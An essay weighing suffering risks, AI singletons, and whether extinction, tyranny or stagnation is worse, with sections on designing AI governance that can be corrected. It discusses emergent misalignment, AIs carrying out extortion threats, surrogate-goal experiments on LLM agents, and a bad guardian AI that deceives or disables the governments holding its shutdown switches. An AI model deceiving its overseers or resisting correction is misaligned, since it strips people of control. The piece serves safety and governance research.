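An AI whose goals are almost right could cause more suffering than one whose goals are entirely wrong. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI pursuing one of them would cause suffering only as a side effect. An AI meant to reduce suffering has to consider it in every decision, and a small error could make the AI pursue suffering instead. In a low-stakes example from 2019, a bug made an OpenAI language model maximize the outputs that people rated poorly instead of minimizing them. The error could also be in the values the AI learns. In Victorian London, some people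 opposed anesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to past values might similarly rank something trivial above relieving pain.

Better alignment methods could therefore temporarily increase the risk of suffering. Suppose a new method cuts the chance of complete failure from 50 to 20 per cent but raises the chance of a near miss from 1 to 3 per cent. Extinction becomes much less likely, but an AI that creates suffering on purpose becomes three times as likely. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that an AI with a reversed goal would not pursue the outcomes people most want to avoid.

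Training can also produce malice that nobody intended. In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes its work on emergent misalignment, in which language models that learn one narrow kind of bad behavior often become malicious more generally. It also worked on inoculation prompting, a remedy in which developers explicitly request the bad behavior during training so that the model does not adopt it as part of its character. A malicious or near-miss AI would control everything if it were a singleton, but as one power among many it would control only some of the world's resources, and the others could oppose it.

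### How independent powers could cause suffering

Competition can erode what people value, and it could also make misery profitable. Bostrom notes that happy minds might not be the most productive. If anxious or unhappy uploads did more work, firms that employed happy ones would lose business. Sotala and Gloor reply that Hanson's more hopeful view of uploads depends on economic pressure favoring well-being.

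They also suspect that undirected change tends to make lives worse, because a good life requires many things to go right and one failure may be enough to spoil it. If a good life had ten independent requirements, and competition left each with a 90 per cent chance of being met, all ten would be met only about 35 per cent of the time. However, people in the slums of Calcutta report more satisfaction with their lives than outsiders might expect. This is only partly reassuring, because people can be satisfied with their lives overall and still be in pain.

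People have caused mass suffering before, though few wanted it for its own sake. Ships took close to 12 million Africans across the Atlantic into slavery, and the meat industry killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020, many of them raised in factory farms. Both happened in a world of many powers. One optimistic reply is that people are lazy rather than evil, so they would give up cruel methods for easier ones. Machines reduced the demand for slaves, and meat grown from cells might end factory farming if it became cheaper. But this would help only where the painless method was also the cheapest.

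Some cruelty is deliberate, and a decentralized world has no authority that can forbid it everywhere. Rome staged gladiator fights for entertainment, and a future society might fill its games with conscious characters for players to kill. Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807, and its navy freed about 150,000 people from slave ships over the following decades, but the Atlantic trade lasted until the 1860s. Outsiders could do even less if the owners of star systems could repel any attacker. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that gives every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one person in 100,000 used theirs for torture, there would be about 80,000 such places.

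### Threats between powers

A hostile power could coerce a rival that cares about suffering by creating, or threatening to create, great numbers of suffering minds. Sotala and Gloor warn that if designers gave an AI the fallback goal of reducing suffering, in case its main goals failed, other superintelligences would have a reason to cause suffering in order to coerce it. A singleton has no rivals, so it would face this danger only if it met an alien civilization.

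A threat causes suffering only if bargaining fails and somebody carries it out, perhaps to keep a reputation for following through. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares such failures to war, which can leave every side worse off than a compromise would have. It expects that the causes of war between rational states could also lead AIs into conflict. Althaus and Baumann add that malevolent people are probably more willing to make threats, and that AI systems might inherit this willingness from them.

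Because bargaining will sometimes fail, some researchers have recently looked for ways to make failure less harmful. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study agreements that leave both sides better off however the conflict turns out. Their example is a version of the game of Chicken, in which each side either dares or swerves. The table gives the payoffs, with the first side's listed first.

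| What happens | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff with the agreement is half the original plus 2.5, so the two sides have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. In both versions, a side does equally well on average by daring or swerving if it thinks the other has a 1 in 6 chance of daring. If both dare with that probability, they clash 1 time in 36 with or without the agreement, but the agreement makes a clash less severe, with a payoff of -2 for each side instead of -9.

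To achieve these payoffs, the two sides make binding promises before they play. The game also lets the second side concede completely, which is worth 8 to the first side and nothing to the second. If at least one side chooses to swerve, the second side concedes and the first pays it 3, 4 or 5 in compensation. If both choose to dare, a lottery gives them a 5 in 12 chance of a real clash, and otherwise both swerve. Some harm has to remain, because each side would be readier to dare if a clash did no harm. The chance of daring at which both choices do equally well would then rise from 1 in 6 to 1 in 4, and the two sides would clash more often. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, allowing payments made such agreements possible much more often than earlier methods did.

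The scheme works only if each side can make promises the other believes, which is difficult between strong states. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) explores whether AIs could limit the damage of failed bargaining by basing their decisions on one another's inner workings. Doing this would be difficult if, as Assadi suspects, the AIs understood their own workings poorly.

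Surrogate goals are a way to redirect threats towards something harmless. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. If Bob's AI agent cares as much about preventing her from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements, she can threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give language models such a goal in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). They tested the models on 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money.

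A plain instruction worked poorly. Training the models on suitable responses made them treat the two kinds of threat almost alike. So did having them detect a money-burning threat, translate it into an ordinary one and answer the translation, with each step in a separate conversation. This three-step method had the fewest side effects. In situations that involved burning money but no threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 per cent, while training changed them by about 9 per cent.

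These results are encouraging, but the test was simple. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could only give in or refuse, and every harmless threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. A real opponent would also have to believe that the agent cared about the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk is drafting policies that would encourage AI companies to use safe Pareto improvements, and is studying when such efforts might backfire.

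### Shulman's argument that happiness would outweigh suffering

In 2012 Carl Shulman gave a reason to think that futures with more suffering than happiness are unlikely. He coined the word hedonium, which EA Forum's *Hedonium* defines as resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and its opposite, dolorium, for pain. He assumed that hedonium would produce pleasure as energy-efficiently as dolorium would produce pain. As Sotala and Gloor explain the argument, these optimized kinds of matter could outweigh all ordinary happiness and suffering even if a civilization spent only a small part of its resources on them. Since more people want to create happiness than suffering, even a slight benevolent bias could make the total positive.

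Suppose optimized matter produces 1,000 times as much feeling as ordinary life does with the same resources. One per cent of resources go to hedonium (matter optimized for pleasure), 0.1 per cent go to dolorium (matter optimized for suffering), and the rest support ordinary misery. On a scale where a world entirely devoted to ordinary misery scores −1, the total is 1,000 × (0.01 − 0.001) − 0.989, or about +8.

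An uncompassionate singleton could block this outcome by preventing anyone from creating hedonium. In a decentralized world, a few benevolent powers would be enough to bring it about. If each of twenty independent powers had a 10 per cent chance of creating hedonium, the chance that at least one did would be 88 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a singleton.

But even powers that are not cruel might create dolorium to extort others. In the example, if they carried out enough threats to raise dolorium's share from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent, the total would fall to about −2. Even without extortion, the original 0.1 per cent contains as much suffering as a whole world of ordinary misery. A benevolent bias therefore gives some protection against net suffering, but it doesn't prevent astronomical suffering.

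Knutsson (2017) doubts that it makes sense to call pleasure and pain equally energy-efficient until somebody defines a unit of each, just as it would be unclear whether fear or pride used less energy. Even if pleasure and pain did use equal energy, hardware for pain might be cheaper to build. In the example without extortion, dolorium would have to produce about nine times as much feeling as hedonium from the same resources before the total turned negative. The conclusion could therefore hold despite a moderate difference in efficiency, but not if the units had no meaning.

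### How a singleton changes the risk

If every ruler is equally likely to be cruel, one ruler and many equal, independent rulers cause the same amount of suffering on average, as in the earlier example of ten regions. Having many rulers raises the chance that at least one of them causes astronomical suffering, but lowers the chance that most people suffer.

Other differences could favor either world order. In a decentralized world, neighbors might free victims or take in refugees, but competition and threats would add suffering that a singleton could avoid. A compassionate singleton could also forbid cruelty everywhere, and it might even relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets, which independent powers could ignore. It would be especially useful before people settled space, because distance would later make it hard for civilizations to agree on common rules.

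Suppose independent powers would spend 5 per cent of all resources on things that cause severe suffering. A singleton has a 60 per cent chance of stopping all of it and a 1 per cent chance of being cruel enough to raise the share to 50 per cent. Otherwise it leaves the share at 5 per cent. The expected share under the singleton is about 2.5 per cent, half the share under independent powers, although the worst case is ten times as bad. The singleton would cause more suffering on average only if its chance of being cruel exceeded about 7 per cent.

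The fifth premise is therefore plausible, but it does not by itself favor a decentralized world. A singleton could prevent such suffering everywhere or impose it everywhere, so its best and worst outcomes are both more extreme. A decentralized world is more likely to contain some terrible places, but it could become terrible everywhere only if most of its powers failed in the same way, for instance because competition made misery advantageous to all of them.

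The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction, noting that there is no direct evidence for them and that most intelligent agents have goals other than causing suffering. But nobody has measured any of the quantities needed for a real comparison, such as how likely the people who gain control of advanced AI are to be cruel, or how often AIs would carry out their threats. Researchers could investigate some of these now. The Center has studied whether training AIs on zero-sum games makes them spiteful, but has not yet published the results.

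## Ranking extinction, permanent dystopia and stagnation

Whether a permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction depends on what makes a future good or bad, and philosophers disagree about that. This section compares four outcomes. In extinction, everybody dies soon and with little pain. In a hellish tyranny, most people suffer terribly throughout their lives. In a mild tyranny, people have enough to eat and enjoy much of their time, but nobody can ever criticize or replace the rulers. In comfortable stagnation, people are free and live decently, but knowledge and technology never advance.

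Suppose the three surviving worlds last equally long and have equally many people. A score of zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. An average life scores 50 in the stagnant world, 20 under the mild tyranny and −80 under the hellish one, while a flourishing future would score 100. These numbers are invented, but scores below zero are realistic. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated relying on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than death.

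### Adding up welfare

According to total utilitarianism, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. Extinction adds no lives and scores zero, so stagnation is best, followed by the mild tyranny, extinction and the hellish tyranny.

*Beyond Existential Risk* puts the number of star systems within humanity's reach at about 10^22. If a flourishing civilization could fill them all, a stagnant one that stayed on Earth would achieve less than one part in 10^22 of the possible value. To a total utilitarian, stagnation would therefore be almost as great a loss as extinction. A hellish tyranny that spread to the stars would be far worse than either.

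Counting animals could change the ranking. People kill about 70 billion land animals for food each year, or roughly 700 per eighty-year human life. Leaving wild animals aside, if the average farmed animal's life is more than a 700th as bad as a human life is good, a stagnant world that kept today's farms would have negative total value, and extinction would be better. Writers disagree about whether these animals' lives are bad at all. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites one who thinks chickens raised for meat have the most wretched lives of all farm animals, and two others who conclude that farming these chickens does not cause large-scale suffering.

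Mogensen also describes a version of total utilitarianism that would avoid this result. Each life gets two scores, one for higher goods such as autonomy, art and understanding, and one for ordinary pleasures and pains. The ordinary score matters only when the higher scores are tied. One life rich in higher goods then outweighs any number of lives that are bad only in the ordinary way. On this view, a mild tyranny that kept people comfortable but took away their autonomy would be far worse than stagnation.

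According to critical-level utilitarianism, a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some level c. The value of an outcome is

V = (u_1 − c) + (u_2 − c) + … + (u_n − c),

where u_i is the lifetime welfare of person i. Philosophers adopt a positive c mainly to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

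If c is 30, the average life adds 20 to the total in the stagnant world and −10 under the mild tyranny. The mild tyranny is then worse than extinction, and worse the longer it lasts, even though its average subject has a life worth living. If c is 60, stagnation is worse than extinction too. There is no agreed way to set c. Mogensen points out that a c high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion probably implies that most wild animals make the world worse by existing, even if their lives are good for them.

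### Views on which creating happy people is neutral

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody. Many people who find these views attractive accept the procreation asymmetry, which holds that creating a miserable person makes the world worse but creating a happy one makes it neither better nor worse.

How bad extinction is then depends heavily on how it happens. A virus that killed everyone would take decades of life from eight billion people, which is worse for them than a mild tyranny. If people simply stopped having children, the living would lose much less, and the happy lives that never began would not count as a loss.

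The philosopher Nils Holtug argued that the asymmetry makes extinction preferable even to a good future. Any large population will include a few miserable people, whose misery counts against creating it, while everyone else's happiness counts for nothing. Mogensen replies that this assumes a bad thing plus a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing. Compare three worlds:

| World | First person | Second person | Third person |
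|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

If creating happy people is neutral, A is not better than B. C seems better than B, because the third person gains more than the second loses. So A cannot be better than C, because then it would also be better than B. Yet C is just A with one miserable person and one happy person added. The happy life has therefore offset the miserable one, although adding it alone would be neutral.

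By similar reasoning, a new happy life can cancel out a benefit to someone else. The asymmetry therefore gives little reason to prefer extinction, but it makes it hard to show that survival is better. Pettersson (2013) argues in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, however, that it is hard to interpret neutrality in a way that gives no reason to favor an empty future.

On a strict person-affecting view, it is hard to say even that stagnation is better for later generations than a mild tyranny. Different couples would meet and have children under each regime, so after a century or two almost nobody alive under the tyranny would have existed in the freer world. Those people could not complain that the tyranny had made them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and many philosophers regard it as a reason to reject strict person-affecting views.

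### Suffering and rights

On negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts. Extinction is best if it ends all suffering, followed by stagnation, the mild tyranny and the hellish one. In 1958 the philosopher Ninian Smart objected that a negative utilitarian would have to approve of a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly. Mogensen notes that few philosophers today take the view seriously, although many think that suffering matters more than happiness.

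Some weaker views have almost the same consequence. Sotala and Gloor describe one on which no amount of happiness can make up for suffering as bad as torture. They link it to Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, in which a whole city's happiness depends on the misery of one child. If one person in a million endured such suffering, through crime or an untreatable illness, a stagnant world of ten billion people would always contain 10,000 victims and would never discover a cure for the illness. On this view, that world would be worse than extinction, and a mild tyranny with less violent crime could be better than a free society.

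Prioritarians give more weight to helping people the worse off they are. They would therefore especially want to prevent a hellish tyranny, but they could still prefer a mild one to extinction.

According to rights-based theories, a hellish tyranny is wrong because it violates people's right to decent treatment and leaves them no way out. Extinction violates everyone's rights if someone causes it by releasing a deadly virus, but not if an asteroid causes it. Suppose one killing were as serious as a thousand lives without political freedom. Killing eight billion people would then be as serious as eight trillion such lives. A tyranny over ten billion people in each generation would do more wrong than that after 800 generations.

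Many defenders of rights would reject this arithmetic because they see rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, not as quantities to add up. On this view, it could be wrong for a government to impose a tyranny to prevent extinction, even if extinction were the worse outcome.

### A ceiling on good but not on bad

Some people think there is a limit to how good a future can be. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happy, free and peaceful lives. Most people would not give up a guarantee of this future for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction.

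The formula V = tanh(w/50) is one way to represent such a limit, where w is total welfare on a scale that gives the flourishing future 100. The curve rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1. The flourishing future is worth 0.96, stagnation 0.76 and the mild tyranny 0.38. Stagnation has 79 per cent of the value of the flourishing future instead of 50 per cent, and filling every star system in reach with happy people could add only 0.04 more. People who accept a limit should therefore regard stagnation as a much smaller loss than total utilitarians do.

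A limit on how bad a future can be is much harder to believe. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a "common-sense infernotopia", in which all the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings living very long lives in agony. Someone can let this happen or use a technology that will either painlessly end civilization first or make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times larger is ten times as bad, the gamble is worthwhile only when the chance of the larger hell is below 1 in 10. The essay states the condition as a chance of a painless end below 1 in 10, apparently by mistake. MacAskill and Assadi think it at least fairly plausible that badness grows in proportion to the size of the hell.

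If there is a ceiling on good but no floor on bad, and the common-sense utopia is already close to the ceiling, then a hell that filled all 10^22 star systems would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Any chance of such a hell greater than 1 in 10^22 would make human survival bad on average, and promoting extinction might be one of the best things to do. MacAskill and Assadi count this against arguments that use a ceiling to give existential risk priority. They also object that, with a ceiling, the value of saving lives today depends on how happy ancient societies or distant aliens were.

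| Theory | Order from best to worst | What could change the order |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Stagnation, mild tyranny, extinction, hellish tyranny | Enough animal suffering would put extinction first |
| Critical-level utilitarianism (c = 30) | Stagnation, extinction, mild tyranny, hellish tyranny | A higher critical level would put extinction first |
| Person-affecting views, for people alive now | Stagnation, mild tyranny, extinction, hellish tyranny | If people simply stopped having children, extinction might be neither better nor worse than the two milder worlds |
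| Negative utilitarianism | Extinction, stagnation, mild tyranny, hellish tyranny | Human extinction might leave animals suffering |
| Rights-based views | Stagnation, then mild tyranny or extinction, then hellish tyranny | The cause of extinction, and whether violations add up |
| Value with a ceiling but no floor | Stagnation, mild tyranny, extinction, hellish tyranny | Even a tiny chance that a surviving world turned hellish would put extinction first |

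On every theory, the hellish tyranny ranks last and stagnation ranks above the mild tyranny. Extinction ranks first, second or third, depending on the theory.

### What people mean by tyranny

Several writers have suggested that a tyranny could be worse than extinction, nearly always with a qualification. Caplan's 2008 chapter raises the possibility that an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse. In a passage that Econlib (2008) reproduces, Caplan also warns that uniting countries against global threats may be "the greater threat". The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) suggests that humanity might be better off extinct than living for ages under an especially brutal totalitarian world government. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says that a truly perpetual dystopia might be worse than extinction.

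In an article that Annabaa (2020) reprinted, Tucker Davey of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, said that a regime worse than extinction would leave people with no freedom, privacy, hope of escape or control over their lives. People under such a regime might not be in constant pain, so a total utilitarian might well judge their lives worth living. Someone who gave great weight to autonomy might agree with Davey.

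The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer seems to take the opposite side in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020). He argues that technology keeps becoming more powerful and cheaper, and that people can use almost any technology to cause harm. Eventually, in his view, one person will be able to destroy humanity, and among eight billion people somebody will want to. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, about 100 trillion lives are at stake, so even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

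Huemer considers strict control of the most dangerous technologies and better defenses against them, but doubts that anyone could foresee every threat. The remaining option is to monitor everyone closely, including government officials. Huemer ends by asking readers for a better idea.

Huemer admits that the title exaggerates his conclusion. His argument supports "a pretty intrusive state" but not concentration camps, a ban on criticizing the government or the abolition of private property. This state would be milder than the mild tyranny, whose subjects can't criticize their rulers. Huemer could agree with the Global Priorities Project that a brutal tyranny would be worse than extinction. They would then disagree about how likely an intrusive state is to become a brutal one.

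Armstrong asks whether life in today's imperfect democracies is so intolerable that extinction would be better, a test that helps separate bad regimes from unbearable ones. Very few people would say yes, so a world government with ordinary faults is better than extinction by most people's standards. In *Singleton*, Armstrong calls a world government acceptable if it is at least as good as any developed democracy today.

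The test also applies to dictatorships. Mogensen cites a survey in which 64 per cent of people in Uzbekistan, then a harsh dictatorship, called themselves very happy, compared with 32 per cent worldwide. People in a police state may not answer honestly, and they may be comparing their lives with worse ones nearby. Still, the figure makes it hard to assume that life under every tyranny is worse than no life at all. The test is weaker for permanent regimes, because people in today's dictatorships can leave or hope for change, and that hope may be part of what makes their lives bearable. It also won't persuade anyone who thinks that only suffering counts.

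### What surveys show

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 78 per cent of 183 Americans called extinction bad. They then tested Parfit's claim that the difference between a near-total catastrophe and extinction is greater than the difference between peace and that catastrophe. Participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who put them in the expected order then said whether the greater difference was between the first two or the last two. Participants who chose the last two judged extinction to be uniquely bad, much worse than a disaster that leaves survivors.

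Different groups saw different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. Participants in a third group were reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and those in a fourth were told that the future would be very long and happy if anyone survived.

| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
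|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Happy future for survivors | 77% | 67% |

Most people therefore disagreed with Parfit unless they were told that survivors would have a wonderful future. Schubert and colleagues think participants focused on the immediate deaths and neglected the long term. But 86 per cent of a small group devoted to reducing existential risk found extinction uniquely bad when asked the plain question. In a later blog post, Schubert says the public's views may be unstable, since small changes in wording shifted them so much.

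*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found similar attitudes to extinction in the United States and China. Between 66 and 70 per cent of participants called extinction within about a century bad, 21 to 27 per cent called it neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 per cent called it good. Americans ranked preventing extinction below improving healthcare and reducing poverty, although their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent.

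None of these surveys asked people to compare extinction with a permanent tyranny. The closest evidence comes from experiments on imaginary populations. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2021), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked people to judge populations of different sizes with different mixtures of happy and unhappy lives. Participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, which fits total utilitarianism better than the procreation asymmetry. But some of their judgments would be a problem for any theory. For example, they preferred adding suffering people to an already miserable world if the newcomers raised average happiness.

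The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues from this research that ordinary moral views, on average, support giving priority to preventing futures with very large numbers of miserable beings. If so, most people would probably consider a hellish tyranny worse than extinction. They might consider a mild one better than extinction, but nobody has tested this directly.

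### The chance of escape

Humanity might one day escape a tyranny but could not recover from extinction. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." Nobody could be certain that a tyranny would last forever, so survival under even a seemingly permanent one would have some option value.

Suppose people have a chance q of escaping from the hellish tyranny into the flourishing future, soon enough that the years before escape hardly count. The tyranny's expected value is then 100q − 80(1 − q), which is above extinction's value of zero if q is above 44 per cent. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, q has to be above 89 per cent. With a critical level of 30, the mild tyranny is better than extinction if q is above 12.5 per cent. Option value can therefore reverse the critical-level ranking even when escape is unlikely, but it makes a hellish tyranny better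 than extinction only if escape is fairly likely.

A regime can also get worse. If the mild tyranny has a 20 per cent chance of giving way to a flourishing future and a 10 per cent chance of turning hellish, its expected value rises from 20 to 26. Weighting suffering tenfold lowers it to −46. People who agree on the probabilities can therefore disagree about whether survival is better than extinction, depending on how heavily they weigh suffering.

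One argument for survival is that future people could still choose extinction if life proved not to be worth living. This argument works well for the stagnant world, where people are free to decide together. Under a tyranny, the rulers would decide, and they may be the only people enjoying life. In a hellish tyranny, the victims might not be able to end their own lives.

### Intelligent life after humans

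If humans went extinct, another species might have time to build a civilization. Mogensen notes that an engineered pandemic would be unlikely to kill distantly related animals, because diseases seldom pass between them and humans. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, and mammals took only 66 million years after the dinosaurs died out to produce human civilization. But only one species has built a civilization in over 500 million years of animal life, and Huemer thinks there is a good chance that intelligent life would never return.

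If there were a 10 per cent chance of a successor civilization as good as the stagnant world, extinction would score 5 instead of zero. Extinction would be better than the mild tyranny only if that chance exceeded 40 per cent. Mogensen doubts that people should trust a successor species to have good values, though humans' own values are no doubt badly mistaken too.

The cause of extinction also matters here, because a misaligned AI that killed everyone might keep control of the planet and prevent any successor species from arising. A permanent tyranny would probably prevent this too, since its rulers would be unlikely to let another species rival them.

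For people who care mainly about suffering, the survival of animals is a reason to oppose human extinction. Smart's weapon would end all suffering only if it killed every creature that can feel pain. A pandemic that killed only humans would end factory farming, but wild animals would go on starving and eating one another for hundreds of millions of years, and nobody would be left who might one day help them.

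## Whether a singleton can be designed to fail partially

Even a bad regime can be preferable to extinction if people have a chance of escaping it, so it matters a great deal whether designers can build a singleton whose failure would leave people a way out. One test of a proposed safeguard is whether it would still work after the singleton had turned bad. A limit that a singleton observes only while it has good intentions may prevent honest mistakes, but it would not contain a tyranny.

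### Different societies under one authority

If a singleton maintained different societies within itself, as Bostrom suggests, emigration and imitation could still correct a badly run region. A superintelligent singleton might increase this variety with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the successful ones.

Letting regions follow different policies would help most with honest mistakes. In 1980 China opened Shenzhen and three other special economic zones to foreign investment and market prices, while central planning continued elsewhere. If the experiment had failed, most of the damage would have been local. It succeeded, and the government extended similar rules to other cities. A single party ruled the whole country, but it could still learn from the differences between regions.

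Regions can keep different systems only as long as the central authority permits it. In 1984 China promised that Hong Kong would keep its own system for fifty years after Britain handed it over in 1997. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on the city, and by the end of 2025 the main opposition parties had disbanded. More than 150,000 people moved to Britain under a special visa, but a singleton's subjects would have no other country to move to.

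### An enforcer that stays in the background

Bostrom's nearly invisible enforcer would guarantee security and otherwise leave people alone. Its honest mistakes would mostly concern security, so they would do less damage than the mistakes of a government that ran the economy. But it would still have the power to disarm any army, however rarely it used that power. If it turned bad, it could do as much harm as a singleton that governed openly, and people who seldom noticed it might take longer to see the change.

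A safer enforcer would have to lack the means to govern. A reader of Armstrong's *Singleton* proposed a "non-sovereign singleton" that would control only existential risks. The model was the medieval Catholic Church, which collected about a tenth of peasants' income across Europe while the states there were often at war. The reader imagined that every country has some people who care about existential risk and others who don't. If people who didn't care began dangerous research in one country, the enforcer would expose the research, and those who did care would stop it with help from other countries.

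If this enforcer failed, countries would still have their own armies and could ignore it. But a strong country could also ignore it while it was working properly. In 1935 the League of Nations condemned Italy's invasion of Ethiopia and imposed sanctions, but these excluded oil, and Italy completed the conquest. A body that strong countries can defy is not a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

### Federal division of powers

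A federation gives its regions powers that the central government cannot legally take away. In 1932 Prussia had about three-fifths of Germany's population, its own elected government and a large police force. On July 20 the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, removed that government by emergency decree. Its ministers went to court instead of using the police to resist. In October the court ruled partly in their favor, but Papen kept control of the state. When Hitler became chancellor three months later, the Nazis took over the Prussian police almost at once.

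Legal division must therefore be backed by physical division. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes this for a group of nine countries led by the United States. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding members would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of six. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. In a related note, Forethought recommends fixing each country's share of the votes, since a country could otherwise gain control by creating digital citizens.

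These measures would make it hard for one government to seize the project. But the AI needs usable weights to run, so a government that controlled a data center might be able to copy them there. The founders could also agree to dominate everyone else, and the other countries would have no switch.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes internal auditors, a separate team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development, and plans for dealing with an internal power grab. Auditors might detect a takeover early, but someone would still need enough power to stop it.

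### Authority that expires

MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk*, recommend reauthorization clauses for major treaties, especially those on space and the rights of digital beings. A treaty with such a clause lapses unless its members renew it. A guardian's authority could lapse in the same way, which would give people a regular chance to correct its design.

Two postwar institutions began with a commitment to renegotiate their terms, but only Intelsat did so. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes this organization, which built the first global satellite communications network. Its interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes but required it to convene talks on a permanent arrangement. Those talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40 per cent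 and took management away from an American company.

The founders of the United Nations gave a few great powers permanent seats and a veto in the Security Council. To reassure the other countries, they promised to review the Charter within ten years, but the review never took place. As Ponzio (2026) explains in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, in 1955 the members agreed only to hold a conference at "an appropriate time." A committee kept reporting that the time had not come, until it stopped meeting in the late 1960s. Even if the conference had met, every permanent member would have had to ratify any change to the Charter.

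The United States had reason to bargain over Intelsat because it wanted other countries to join the network and needed their consent for ground stations. The permanent members of the Security Council needed nothing in return for their veto. A singleton would be like them, since it could defeat any challenge. Forethought's draft treaty for an AGI project sets a deadline for permanent arrangements, five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is earlier, but by then the project might be strong enough to ignore it.

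Expiry can also destroy good agreements. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, finm (2026) argues that some deals, such as insurance against lightning, are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. Suppose two countries have equal chances of winning a race to AGI and agree that the winner will share the gains. If the agreement expired after the race, the winner would have no selfish reason to renew it.

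### The dilemma of correction

An outside party that could switch a guardian off when it went wrong could also do so when it was right, or use the threat to take control. The switch is useless against a tyranny if the guardian can defeat the outside party, but a guardian that can't is not supreme and so is not fully a singleton.

Dividing control of the switch among several parties eases the dilemma. Suppose nine governments each have a 70 per cent chance of recognizing and acting on a real failure, and a 5 per cent chance per year of wanting to switch off a guardian that is working well, through error or malice. If their judgments are independent, the chances of a warranted and an unwarranted shutdown depend on how many governments must agree.

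| Governments that must agree | Chance of stopping a bad guardian | Chance of wrongly stopping a good one within a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 57% |
| 4 | 97% | 6% |
| 6 | 73% | 0.01% |
| 9 | 4% | Almost zero |

A rule requiring four of the nine governments would work fairly well. The weak point is again the assumption that they are independent, because a bad guardian might deceive or disable all nine at once. If it could do that half the time, the chance of stopping it under this rule would fall from 97 to about 49 per cent. The nine governments would also become the highest authority, so the new concern would be that they might fail.

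Constitutional courts face the same dilemma. In 2010 Hungary's court struck down a retroactive tax on severance pay. The governing party, which had a two-thirds majority in parliament, responded by restricting the court's power over budget and tax laws, and then added four judges to the existing eleven. The majority that allowed parliament to correct the court also allowed it to subvert the court. But when a court is hard to overrule, its mistakes are hard to correct. In 1857 the United States Supreme Court held, in the Dred Scott case, that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories. Overturning that decision took a civil war and amendments to the Constitution.

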